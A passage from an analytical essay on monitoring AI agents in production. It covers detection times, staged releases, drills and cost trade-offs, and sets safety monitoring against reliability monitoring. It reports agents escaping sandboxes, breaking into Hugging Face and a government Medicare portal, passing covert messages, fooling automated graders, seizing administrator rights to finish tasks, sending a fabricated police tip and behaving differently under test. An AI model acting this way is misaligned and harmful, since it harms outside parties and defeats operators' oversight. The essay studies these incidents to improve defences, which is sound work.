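The third change matters most for a case like that of 27 June, because uncertainty now leads to a pause by default. If both 30-minute targets had held on 19 July, responders would have paused the runs by about 13:03, before agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43. OpenAI has not published how often it meets these targets. Frequent false alarms would also make the rule disruptive, since every unresolved one would pause an experiment.

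### The Medicare portal and the search through old runs

On 18 June 2026, another OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent read both public and non-public files. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence that it had accessed anyone's personal Medicare details.

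OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach only when it reviewed old runs after the Hugging Face incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government emails and text messages, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the case by 12 August, after a review of billions of runs. Detection therefore took up to 55 days. The run had presumably finished long before then, in which case an immediate halt in August would have prevented nothing.

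The review could find the case only because the records still existed. Under a 30-day retention period, OpenAI would have deleted the trace in July.

OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach and about four weeks after documenting it. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They saw it after 35 and a half hours, began validating the flaw the following Monday and told Australia's signals intelligence agency on Tuesday 15 September.

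Searching old records did not find everything. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, describes further activity that the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller discovered about four months after it happened. From 13 May, agents used two Hugging Face accounts to send unusual files to the company's servers, perhaps to test for weaknesses. Researchers said they had no evidence of a successful breach at that point. OpenAI says it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but researchers told Reuters that the activity went beyond the published description.

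In another case, involving the software repository RubyGems, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI staff learned of their agents' role only after an outside group, the Nightingale Collective, found it. Agents leave evidence on other people's systems, so outsiders can sometimes find what a company's own search misses.

### Cases at Anthropic, Google and Meta

Other companies have reported similar incidents with less detail about timing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta announced that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached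 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). If the earliest breach happened in April, Anthropic could have taken up to about four months to recognise it.

The evidence on Google is thinner. A Ukrainian news report about the Medicare case, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, mentions that Google's Gemini gained access to three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May 2026. It calls this the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's evaluations began earlier.

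### Disclosure is a different delay

The Medicare case took up to 55 days to detect and 84 to reach the Australian government. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took nine days to recognise its role and one more to announce it. Including disclosure times in a table of detection times would make an operator that investigates before publishing appear to have weak monitoring.

The median time to disclosure for the 59 incidents in Manifold Security's ledger is 70 days, which is not the same as time to detection. Manifold is a vendor, so it has a commercial interest in how serious the problem appears. Any such ledger also leaves out undisclosed incidents, some of which may have already waited longer than any on the list.

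The final table gives times to detection and halt, with two production faults from 2025 for comparison. Times in brackets run from onset.

| Case | Onset | Detection | Halt | What caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy, production | 24 April 2025 | 27 April (3 days) | Rollback complete about 29 April (5 days) | User feedback and internal signals |
| Anthropic's routing bug, production | 5 August 2025 | Late August (about 3 weeks) | First fix 4 September (30 days) | User complaints |
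| OpenAI agents' messaging, training and tests | 12 May 2026 | 27 June (46 days) | 5 July (54 days), but tests resumed on 7 July | Security monitoring tool |
| Hugging Face break-in, as Hugging Face saw it | 11 July 2026 | 11–13 July (up to 58 hours) | 13 July | Anomaly detection with a language model |
| The same break-in, as OpenAI saw it | 11 July 2026 | 20 July (9 days) | Hugging Face had ended it on 13 July | A security alert, then contact with Hugging Face |
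| Medicare portal, training or test run | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August (up to 55 days) | None reported | Review of old runs |
| Further probing of Hugging Face | 13 May 2026 | About 4 months | None reported | Outside researcher |
| Anthropic's three breaches, tests | April 2026 at the earliest | By 30 July | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google's three breaches, test | May 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
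| Meta's case, test | Unclear | By 26 August 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |

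## What monitoring an ordinary reliability case requires

Few companies run hacking tests like the one that OpenAI's agents escaped, but many run agents that can lose them money in ordinary ways. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives three examples. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. Losses like these would justify eight measures even for an operator that cares only about service quality, cost, contracts and liability, not catastrophe.

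| Measure | Ordinary loss that justifies it | Detection time it can offer |
|---|---|---|
| Versioned traces | Disputes the firm can't settle; days spent searching for a cause | None alone, but evidence is usually searchable within seconds of a step |
| Quality indicator with an alert | Lost customers; penalties under a contract that promises a level of quality | Hours to days |
| Cost and loop limits | A runaway bill; an outage when a loop uses up shared capacity | Seconds to minutes |
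| Alerts on actions outside permission | Deleted data; unauthorised purchases | Seconds, or before the action if the check is inline |
| Judging a random sample | Bad advice that creates liability | Days to weeks |
| Report channel with a named owner | Compensation; bad publicity | Hours for a widespread fault |
| Tested rollback | Losses that continue after detection | None, but it can cut the response to minutes |
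| Fault-injection drills | Any of these losses, if a monitor has silently stopped working | For a broken monitor, at most the time between drills |

Most of the other measures depend on traces, although traces detect nothing by themselves. They should record the versions of the model, instructions and tools, so that staff can tell whether a fault began when one of them changed. Traces also provide evidence in a dispute, and the law will require logs for some high-risk uses.

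Limits on model calls cost little and act quickly. Suppose an agent gets stuck at 18:00 on a Friday and makes a two-cent model call every two seconds. By 09:00 on Monday it has made 113,400 calls and spent $2,268. A limit of 100 calls per run would have stopped it after 200 seconds and $2. A stuck agent can also disrupt healthy work by using up the customer's rate limit, which is the number of calls a provider allows in a given period. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which uses data from over a thousand of the company's customers, found that 2% of model calls failed in March 2026. Rate limits caused about 8.4 million of those failures, almost a third.

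Permission alerts work only if permissions are narrow. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and can write to any file. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs without exceeding its permissions, so no alert fires. The New York chatbot didn't need to exceed any permission to give bad advice either, and catching such advice requires someone to judge the content.

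*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes how some teams use a judge model to score its confidence in each answer and send the low-confidence ones to experts, who also check a random sample of the rest. The random sample can reveal faults in answers to which the judge gave high confidence scores.

A report channel needs an owner because reports don't help detect problems until someone reads them. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach sat in a public inbox for 35 and a half hours. Rollback also needs testing because the old version may no longer work, as Knight's staff discovered, or may no longer exist. Datadog found that GPT-4o was still its customers' most common model in March 2026, although OpenAI had already retired it from ChatGPT. A deployer whose fallback is an old hosted model should check regularly that the provider still offers it.

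### Staged release

According to Google's *Canarying Releases*, most of the company's incidents follow a new release or a configuration change, so monitoring is most useful just after a change. In a staged release, also called a canary release, the new version first serves a small share of traffic while the old version serves the rest. The operator rolls the new version back if it does noticeably worse, and otherwise increases its share.

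Suppose a service produces a million outputs a day, and a new model doubles the failure rate from 1% to 2%. With the strict alarm threshold from the earlier calculation, detecting the increase takes about 3,500 judged outputs. The table compares three ways to release the model, assuming a rollback takes an hour.

| Release | Outputs judged per day | Time to detection | Extra bad outputs before detection | Extra bad outputs during rollback |
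|---|---|---|---|---|
| To everyone, 1% judged | 10,000 | 8.5 hours | 3,500 | 417 |
| To everyone, all judged | 1,000,000 | 5 minutes | 35 | 417 |
| To 1% of traffic, all of it judged | 10,000 | 8.5 hours | 35 | 4 |

The staged release takes 8.5 hours to reveal the fault, but 99% of outputs still come from the old model during that time. With the same amount of judging, a full release does a hundred times as much harm before detection. Judging every output after a full release finds the fault much sooner, but at a tenth of a cent per output it costs $1,000 a day instead of $10, and more users receive bad outputs during the rollback.

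These times apply only if the judge is perfect. With the imperfect judge from the earlier example, the stage would have to run for just over two days.

The operator also has to measure each version separately. In Google's example, a new version fails 20% of requests but serves only 5% of traffic, so the overall failure rate is 1% and might look like ordinary noise. Comparing the new version with last week's results is risky because people may use the service differently at weekends.

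The right share depends on the size of the service. At 10,000 outputs a day, a 1% stage produces 100 outputs a day and would take 35 days to reveal the doubling, while a 25% stage would take about 34 hours. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* describes a first stage, typically 1% or less, meant to catch crashes, error spikes and slow responses. Google recommends checking for the clearest signs of failure in a small first stage and using larger stages for measures that need more data.

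Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* adds a rule for when to stop routine releases. Once a service has used up its error budget, the team makes only urgent fixes until the service has recovered some of the budget or a new month begins.

### What a small stage cannot reveal

A small stage is unlikely to reveal a rare failure. If a failure happens once in a million runs, a stage of 3,500 runs has a 0.35% chance of including it.

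A rollout stage can end before slow effects appear. Pan and colleagues describe AI insurance agents whose developers learn of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays to patients' approvals. Google advises running a stage for at least as long as one unit of work takes. If a refund counts as finished only after customers have had 30 days to dispute it, the stage would have to last at least 30 days.

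Other faults appear only at scale. Suppose a new model makes twice as many calls per task. In a 1% stage, the service's total calls rise by 1% and nothing goes wrong. After a full release, total calls double and the service may hit its provider's rate limit. The old and new versions can also affect each other through a shared database, or when a conversation moves from one version to the other, and this can make a bad new version look no worse than the old one. Keeping each conversation on one version prevents only the second of these.

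A staged rollout also can't reveal a fault that improves the chosen measures, as GPT-4o's flattery did in its A/B test. And it covers only the deployer's own changes, so if a provider updates a hosted model without notice, all of the deployer's users may get the new version at once.

### Drills that break things on purpose

In Wu's personal-assistant system, 67 automatic checks passed for months without checking anything. Their code was in a field that the checking program didn't read, so the program ran an empty instruction each time and recorded a pass. Wu had a rule that for every new check, someone must deliberately cause the fault it should catch and confirm that the check fails. One new check kept passing during this test, which led Wu to the other broken ones.

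To test the refund agent's monitoring, a staff member could use a test account to make the agent issue a $1 refund outside policy, without warning the person on call. The tester would record when the alert fires, when somebody reads it and when the refund tool is disabled. The operator would otherwise learn these detection and response times only from a real incident.

The drill should test whether the alert reaches someone's phone. Wu's system was once down for nine hours while three alarms failed. A quiet-hours filter blocked even the emergency channel, a second program logged a warning but sent no alert, and a restart script reported success without checking that the system worked. A drill at night could have exposed the problem with the filter.

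If monitors break at random times and the operator tests them monthly, a broken one goes unnoticed for about 15 days on average. But these tests cover only the faults someone thinks to inject. Wu reviewed 15 past incidents and found that the checks in place before each one would not have fully caught any of them. Checks added afterwards give at least partial protection against 13 of them happening again.

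### What deployers do in practice

Deployers record what their agents do much more often than they evaluate it. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* reports a survey of 1,340 people in November and December 2025. Among those with agents in production, 94% had some form of observability and 71.5% could trace individual steps, but only 44.8% evaluated live output, and 22.8% did no evaluation. LangChain sells tools for tracing and evaluation, and 63% of respondents worked in technology, so the figures may not apply to other industries.

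*AlphaEval* (2026) includes a smaller survey of 27 AI product companies affiliated with a start-up accelerator, conducted in December 2025 and January 2026. Seven had no explicit criteria for evaluating their product, and only three had structured test data with automated evaluation. Seventeen reported low confidence in their evaluation.

Many deployers rely on people instead. Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners between July and October 2025 and analysed the 86 whose systems were in production or pilot use. Companies including Google, Amazon and IBM supported the research with gifts. Of the 31 respondents who described how they evaluate these systems, 74% used human checks and 52% used judge models. About two-thirds of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. A person may notice a fault in such a system within minutes, but this protection weakens as agents do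 more on their own.

Agents are also gaining more power to cause harm. In a survey presented at the AI Engineer (2026) World's Fair, a conference for developers, the share of respondents who gave write access to the agents they were building with rose from 52% to 89%. Write access lets an agent change data as well as read it, so permission alerts matter more.

Cleanlab, a software vendor, surveyed 1,837 people in August 2025 for *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025) and focused on the 95 with agents in production. Fewer than a third of these 95 were satisfied with their observability and guardrail tools. Among regulated firms, 70% rebuilt their agent systems at least every three months, and each rebuild can make an old monitor's baseline useless. Neither Cleanlab nor LangChain reports how quickly teams detect faults or whether they rehearse rollbacks.

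Staged release seems better established for ordinary software, at least at some large operators. Dauginis and Chen report in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that CloudKitchens, which runs kitchens for delivery restaurants, uses it for over 80% of its service releases and over 95% of those for critical services. The figures are the company's own and cover software releases, not model changes.

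### The six-agency guidance of May 2026

CISA (2026), a US cyber-security agency, announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. It wrote the guidance with the US National Security Agency and the cyber-security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

The agencies recommend most of the eight measures, including comprehensive logs, monitoring that can trigger alerts or pauses, limits that interrupt long tasks, rollback to a known-good version and tested incident plans. They also advise expanding agents' access and autonomy in phases. This resembles a staged release, except that the agent's permissions grow as well as its share of traffic. A retailer could start by letting its refund agent approve refunds of up to $20, then raise the limit if the agent follows the policy.

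Until standards mature, the agencies advise "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". A purely commercial operator would not accept this as a general rule, because a large enough saving would justify giving up some containment. The agencies also recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which is far from current practice. In Pan's survey, 69% of respondents said their agents retrieve confidential data.

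The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners set no target detection times and give no cost estimates, so an operator still has to work out how much monitoring is worth paying for.

### When monitoring costs more than it saves

An operator might object that full monitoring costs more than the failures it prevents. Whether this is true depends largely on how much each bad output costs:

break-even loss per bad output = yearly cost of monitoring ÷ bad outputs prevented per year.

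Suppose a service gives 10,000 answers a day. Having a model judge every answer at a tenth of a cent each costs $3,650 a year. An hour of human review a day at $50 an hour costs $18,250, and a tenth of an engineer's time costs $20,000. The judge model accounts for less than a tenth of the $41,900 total. Teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed similarly described the cost of running their agents as negligible compared with expert labour.

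Four times a year, a fault adds 100 bad answers a day. Without monitoring, each fault lasts 15 days, the median for Anthropic's published quality faults. With monitoring, it lasts 2.5 days, allowing for an imperfect judge and a few hours to roll back. Monitoring therefore prevents 1,250 bad answers per fault, or 5,000 a year, and breaks even if each bad answer costs $8.38.

| Invented use | Loss per bad answer | Loss prevented per year | Gain or loss after monitoring costs |
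|---|---|---|---|
| Film suggestions | $0.05 | $250 | −$41,650 |
| Search of a firm's own documents | $2 | $10,000 | −$31,900 |
| Refunds | $40 | $200,000 | +$158,100 |

The objection holds for film suggestions and other uses where people can easily ignore or correct a bad answer, such as brainstorming or a first draft that someone will rewrite. It can also hold for small services. At 100 answers a day, the same judge would take about 220 days to detect a doubled failure rate, and customers would probably complain first. A person could instead read all 100 answers in under two hours a day.

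For services near the break-even point, the operator could reduce the cost by judging every answer for the first few weeks after a change and only a small sample after that.

The objection is much weaker for the cheaper measures. A film recommender stuck in a loop can run up the same bill as a refund agent, so both need a spending limit. If an approval step for destructive actions costs $2,000 a year in staff time, it pays for itself by preventing one $500,000 loss every 250 years.

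An operator that has never graded its live output can't know how many bad answers its system gives, so it has little basis for claiming that they cost less than monitoring. Reading 300 randomly chosen answers takes about five hours at a minute each. If none is bad, the operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

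## Where safety monitoring and reliability monitoring part

The eight measures that ordinary losses justify also provide much of what safety monitoring needs. An operator can use the same trace store, on-call rota and halts for both, since disabling a tool takes the same steps whether the agent is faulty or deceptive. Ordinary alerts came before the break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI admits that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It is now adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its existing incident plan.

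Safety monitoring parts from reliability monitoring in what it counts as a failure and in how far it trusts its own evidence.

### Reliable but unsafe

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, distinguishes safety from reliability in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, under given conditions, for as long as it should, while a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable losses. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999, most likely because its legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded and the software responded by shutting off the engines too early. The legs and the software each met their requirements, but the designers had not allowed for how they would interact.

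A system can also be safe but unreliable. A refund agent that stops whenever it is unsure might leave half its cases unfinished without paying a wrong refund.

Making a system more reliable can make it less safe. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up on a hacking task. The longer they worked, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox and join the unsanctioned message board. The same persistence would improve a system's task completion rate.

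Aviation and medicine have separate channels for safety and reliability monitoring. Airlines track delays and failed parts, but a flight that nearly hits another still counts as a success in the punctuality figures if it lands on time. US pilots and controllers can report near misses in confidence to a system that NASA has run since 1976.

Drug makers test each batch against a specification. Separately, they must report serious, unexpected reactions to the US regulator within 15 days, whether or not they think the drug was the cause. Batches of the painkiller Vioxx could pass every factory test even though the drug raised the risk of heart attacks. Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a clinical trial revealed the risk, so reporting reactions isn't always enough either.

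### Frequency and severity

An error budget counts bad events regardless of how much harm each one does. For example, a hypothetical service that gives a million answers a month, with an objective of 98% good answers, can give 20,000 bad ones.

| Failure | Expected number per month | Loss from each | Share of error budget | Expected loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong opening hours | 15,000 | $0.10 | 75% | $1,500 |
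| Refund outside policy | 500 | $40 | 2.5% | $20,000 |
| Intrusion into another company's systems | 0.01 | $5 million | 0.00005% | $50,000 |

The service meets its reliability objective, but ranking its failures by expected loss reverses the order given by how much of the error budget they use. An intrusion would use 0.005% of the budget in the month it happened.

A sceptic could reply that the 0.01 is a guess. The intrusion outranks the refunds only if its chance is above 0.4% a month, or about once in 21 years. By the rule of three, the operator would need 750 months without an intrusion, more than 62 years, to show that the chance is lower. The operator can't settle the question from its own record, so it has to learn from near misses and from other companies' incidents, as airlines do.

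If the operator set a separate objective of zero intrusions, the error budget would be zero, and the burn rate, which divides by the budget, would be undefined. The operator would then have to raise an alert for every suspected intrusion and have someone read it.

### Tests that a model recognises

A language model, unlike a disk, may fail at a different rate when someone is testing it. Rao and colleagues note that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use. They also cite warnings in the literature that a system could change its behaviour when it is aware of a monitor. They list detecting deceptive behaviour as the main barrier specific to security monitoring.

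A clean test record is weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model can recognise tests. If 3,000 test runs show no misbehaviour, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate. But if the model recognises 80% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 600 runs are informative, and the limit rises to 0.5%. In practice nobody knows what share the model recognises. If it recognises every test, the clean record shows nothing about its behaviour elsewhere.

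A model can also mistake real use for a test. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga, describes this happening in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations. A misunderstanding with a partner left the test machines connected to the live internet, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation.

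Judging a random sample of production runs avoids part of the problem, as long as the agent can't tell which runs the judge will read. An operator can also compare how often a monitor flags the same kind of task in tests and in production. A large gap could mean that the model recognises the tests, or that real users set harder tasks.

The July incident partly supports operators who care only about quality and might call these concerns speculative. OpenAI's agents did not disguise their reasoning, and they mostly tried to fool automatic graders, with little sign that they tried to mislead human reviewers. But this is only partly reassuring, because most monitors are also automatic.

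### Averages and single traces

A quality indicator reduces a million traces to one percentage, but safety monitoring may depend on a single trace. On 12 May, for example, an OpenAI agent left the message "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" for other agents. The message would not have changed any average, and it might not have triggered a permission alert, because the agent had used a shared credential that OpenAI had given it.

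Averages can also stay flat while the behaviour they measure gets worse. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind its research model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more significant cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, had risen sharply. A monitor that counted all unauthorised messages together would have missed the change.

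Safety monitoring also needs counts, such as the number of runs that write to the same unexpected place, but a quality indicator counts different things.

### People who are not customers

Customers who receive bad service complain or leave, so the operator notices their losses, but it may not notice losses to people who aren't its customers. OpenAI reports that the July incident did not affect its customers' data or the functionality and availability of its products. Indicators for those products could therefore have looked normal throughout the break-in at Hugging Face.

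According to TechRadar, four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents in training or tests between July and October 2026, and about half reached an outside party. In one, an Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and nobody detected it for 72 days. The police were not a customer, so the tip would not have lowered a customer quality score.

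An operator that counts only its own losses will also halt too late. In the earlier example, where a justified halt prevented $240,000 of harm, the threshold for halting was a 2.5% chance of misbehaviour. Suppose the harm falls on outsiders and the operator expects to pay for a tenth of it. The halt then saves the operator only $24,000, so its threshold rises to 25%.

Attendees at NIST's workshops told Rao and colleagues that developers and deployers lack requirements or incentives to worry about harm to people. Lawsuits could create an incentive. In National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, lawyers predict that new government guidance on such incidents will become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. If victims could recover their full losses, the threshold would return to 2.5%. But they can recover losses only if they know which company's agent harmed them,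 and Hugging Face did not know this when it announced the attack.

### Logs that the system can change

Reliability engineers expect logs to have gaps, but they usually assume the gaps are random. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs are bad and the log loses 100 records. If the losses are random, the measured failure rate stays at about 1%. If an agent deletes the records of its 100 bad runs, the measured rate falls to zero.

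OpenAI's agents tried to hide cheating from an automatic grader by abusing the feature that shortens a long conversation history, inserting malicious code into the grader's workspace and printing text designed to mislead it. They apparently did not alter the logs that OpenAI's monitors read.

The government guidance that the lawyers discuss recommends keeping agents away from monitoring processes and logs, and treating a monitored model's output as a possible attack on the monitor. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that companies should have shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering. In ordinary operations, by contrast, a team that loses a dashboard usually keeps the service running. An agent that must stop whenever its monitor is down loses about 43 minutes a month if the monitor works 99.9% of the time.

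TechRadar recommends relying on records that the receiving system makes, because the agent does not write them. For a refund agent, this could be the payment company's ledger. However, the ledger shows a normal $90 payment from the agent's account, but not that the policy forbade it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop doubted whether network, device and identity monitoring would capture an agent's unauthorised actions.

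Banks and auditors already protect records from dishonest employees, so this precaution is not unique to AI safety. Many ordinary agent deployments could still do without it. For example, a shop that only wants to know whether its chatbot has slowed down has no reason to guard against the chatbot editing its response-time records.

### Success by forbidden means

OpenAI's review of its training runs found agents that completed tasks in ways nobody had intended:

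- One had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw that let it reach the hidden program, copied the answer exactly and earned a reward.
- Another had to publish a post with a particular update time, but the website had no setting for this. The agent discovered that its browser ran with full administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time.

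A completion rate would count both as good.

An operator that chooses models by completion rate can make the same mistake. Suppose the current model completes 90% of tasks and uses forbidden means in 3% of those, while a new model completes 92% and uses forbidden means in 8% of those. The completion rate rises by two percentage points, but the share of tasks completed by permitted means falls from 87.3% to 84.6%. Attendees at NIST's workshops raised this problem as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it.

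A reliability engineer could fix the indicator by counting a task as good only if the agent stayed within its limits. This works when someone can list the limits. OpenAI points out that they are hard to define in training, since developers often want an intelligent agent to find hidden shortcuts.

### "Control incidents" as a category of their own

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies gave this kind of failure a name. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

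An *SI control incident* occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The compromised limits must define the task or ensure human oversight, and they may be explicit or implicit. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. A *near-miss* is an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

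The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. The same event can be both, as at Hugging Face, but an agent that makes an unauthorised financial transaction may cause a control incident without breaking into anything.

The table applies the definition to cases from earlier sections and one new example. The judgements are not the agencies' own.

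| Case | Would ordinary indicators show it? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| An email bot sends false cancellations because of an employee's mistake | Yes, through complaints | No, if it followed its instructions |
| A refund agent breaks policy and earns good reviews | Only if someone checks the policy | Yes, if the refunds are significant |
| Hidden text on a website tells an agent to pay a thief | Perhaps | No, because an adversary directed it |
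| GPT-4o flatters its users | Ratings might rise | Probably not, since it broke no limit on its task |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | No | Yes |

TechRadar objects to excluding actions that an adversary directs, because doing so leaves out many attacks on deployed agents. The distinction may still help investigators, who would look for an attacker if an adversary directed the agent and at the model's training if not. It is less useful when an alert arrives, since the person on call rarely knows who directed the agent and should halt the payment either way.

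The record also includes near-misses, in which no one was harmed. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, describes July tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so 10 in 122 is not a failure rate for products on sale.

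The article proposes a short standard record of such events, including the agent's assignment, the limit it crossed, how the breach was detected and when work resumed. The agencies ask companies to share control incidents and near-misses voluntarily. As with pilots' reports, sharing these would provide more evidence about rare failures than any single operator could collect.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering splitting AI incidents into two parts in its main incident-handling guide. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Malfunctions and agents that break their limits would still be grouped together.

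### Most of safety, or false assurance

One view is that reliability work provides most of what is needed for safety. The July incident partly supports this, because ordinary alerts fired twice before the break-in and the damaging errors were the decisions that followed. The agencies' guidance further supports it, because nine of the ten technical controls in its first practice cite existing cybersecurity guidance and cover familiar measures such as narrow permissions and lists of approved network destinations. The tenth recommends giving agents clear instructions about the limits of their task.

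These are security measures, though, and a company can track answer quality and uptime without adopting them. So the argument is stronger for an operator that is already good at both reliability and security.

The opposing view is that good reliability figures give false assurance about the failures that matter most. OpenAI's two early alerts caught only side effects, namely a burst of network scanning and an overloaded server. Quieter agents might have triggered neither alert, and only a later search uncovered the Medicare breach.

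False assurance can also lead an operator to take more risk. Suppose an operator judges 10,000 runs, finds no unauthorised action and gives the agent access to more systems. The sample shows that the rate of unauthorised actions is below 0.03%, which still allows up to 300 a month if the agent does a million runs a month. If the judge checked only whether the answers were right, the sample puts no limit on that rate.

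Most of the evidence on both sides comes from training and tests, some with safeguards switched off. An operator can collect better evidence about its own production system by adapting another of the agencies' recommendations, which is to replay an incident to verify that strengthened controls would have caught it. The operator could replay traces of known control incidents through its ordinary alerts alone, then again with its safety monitors added. Reliability work provides most of the protection if the ordinary alerts catch 16 of 20 incidents before any harm and the safety monitors add one, but not if the alerts catch four and the monitors add 12. The counts for both alerts and monitors would probably be too high, because the traces come only from incidents that somebody eventually noticed.
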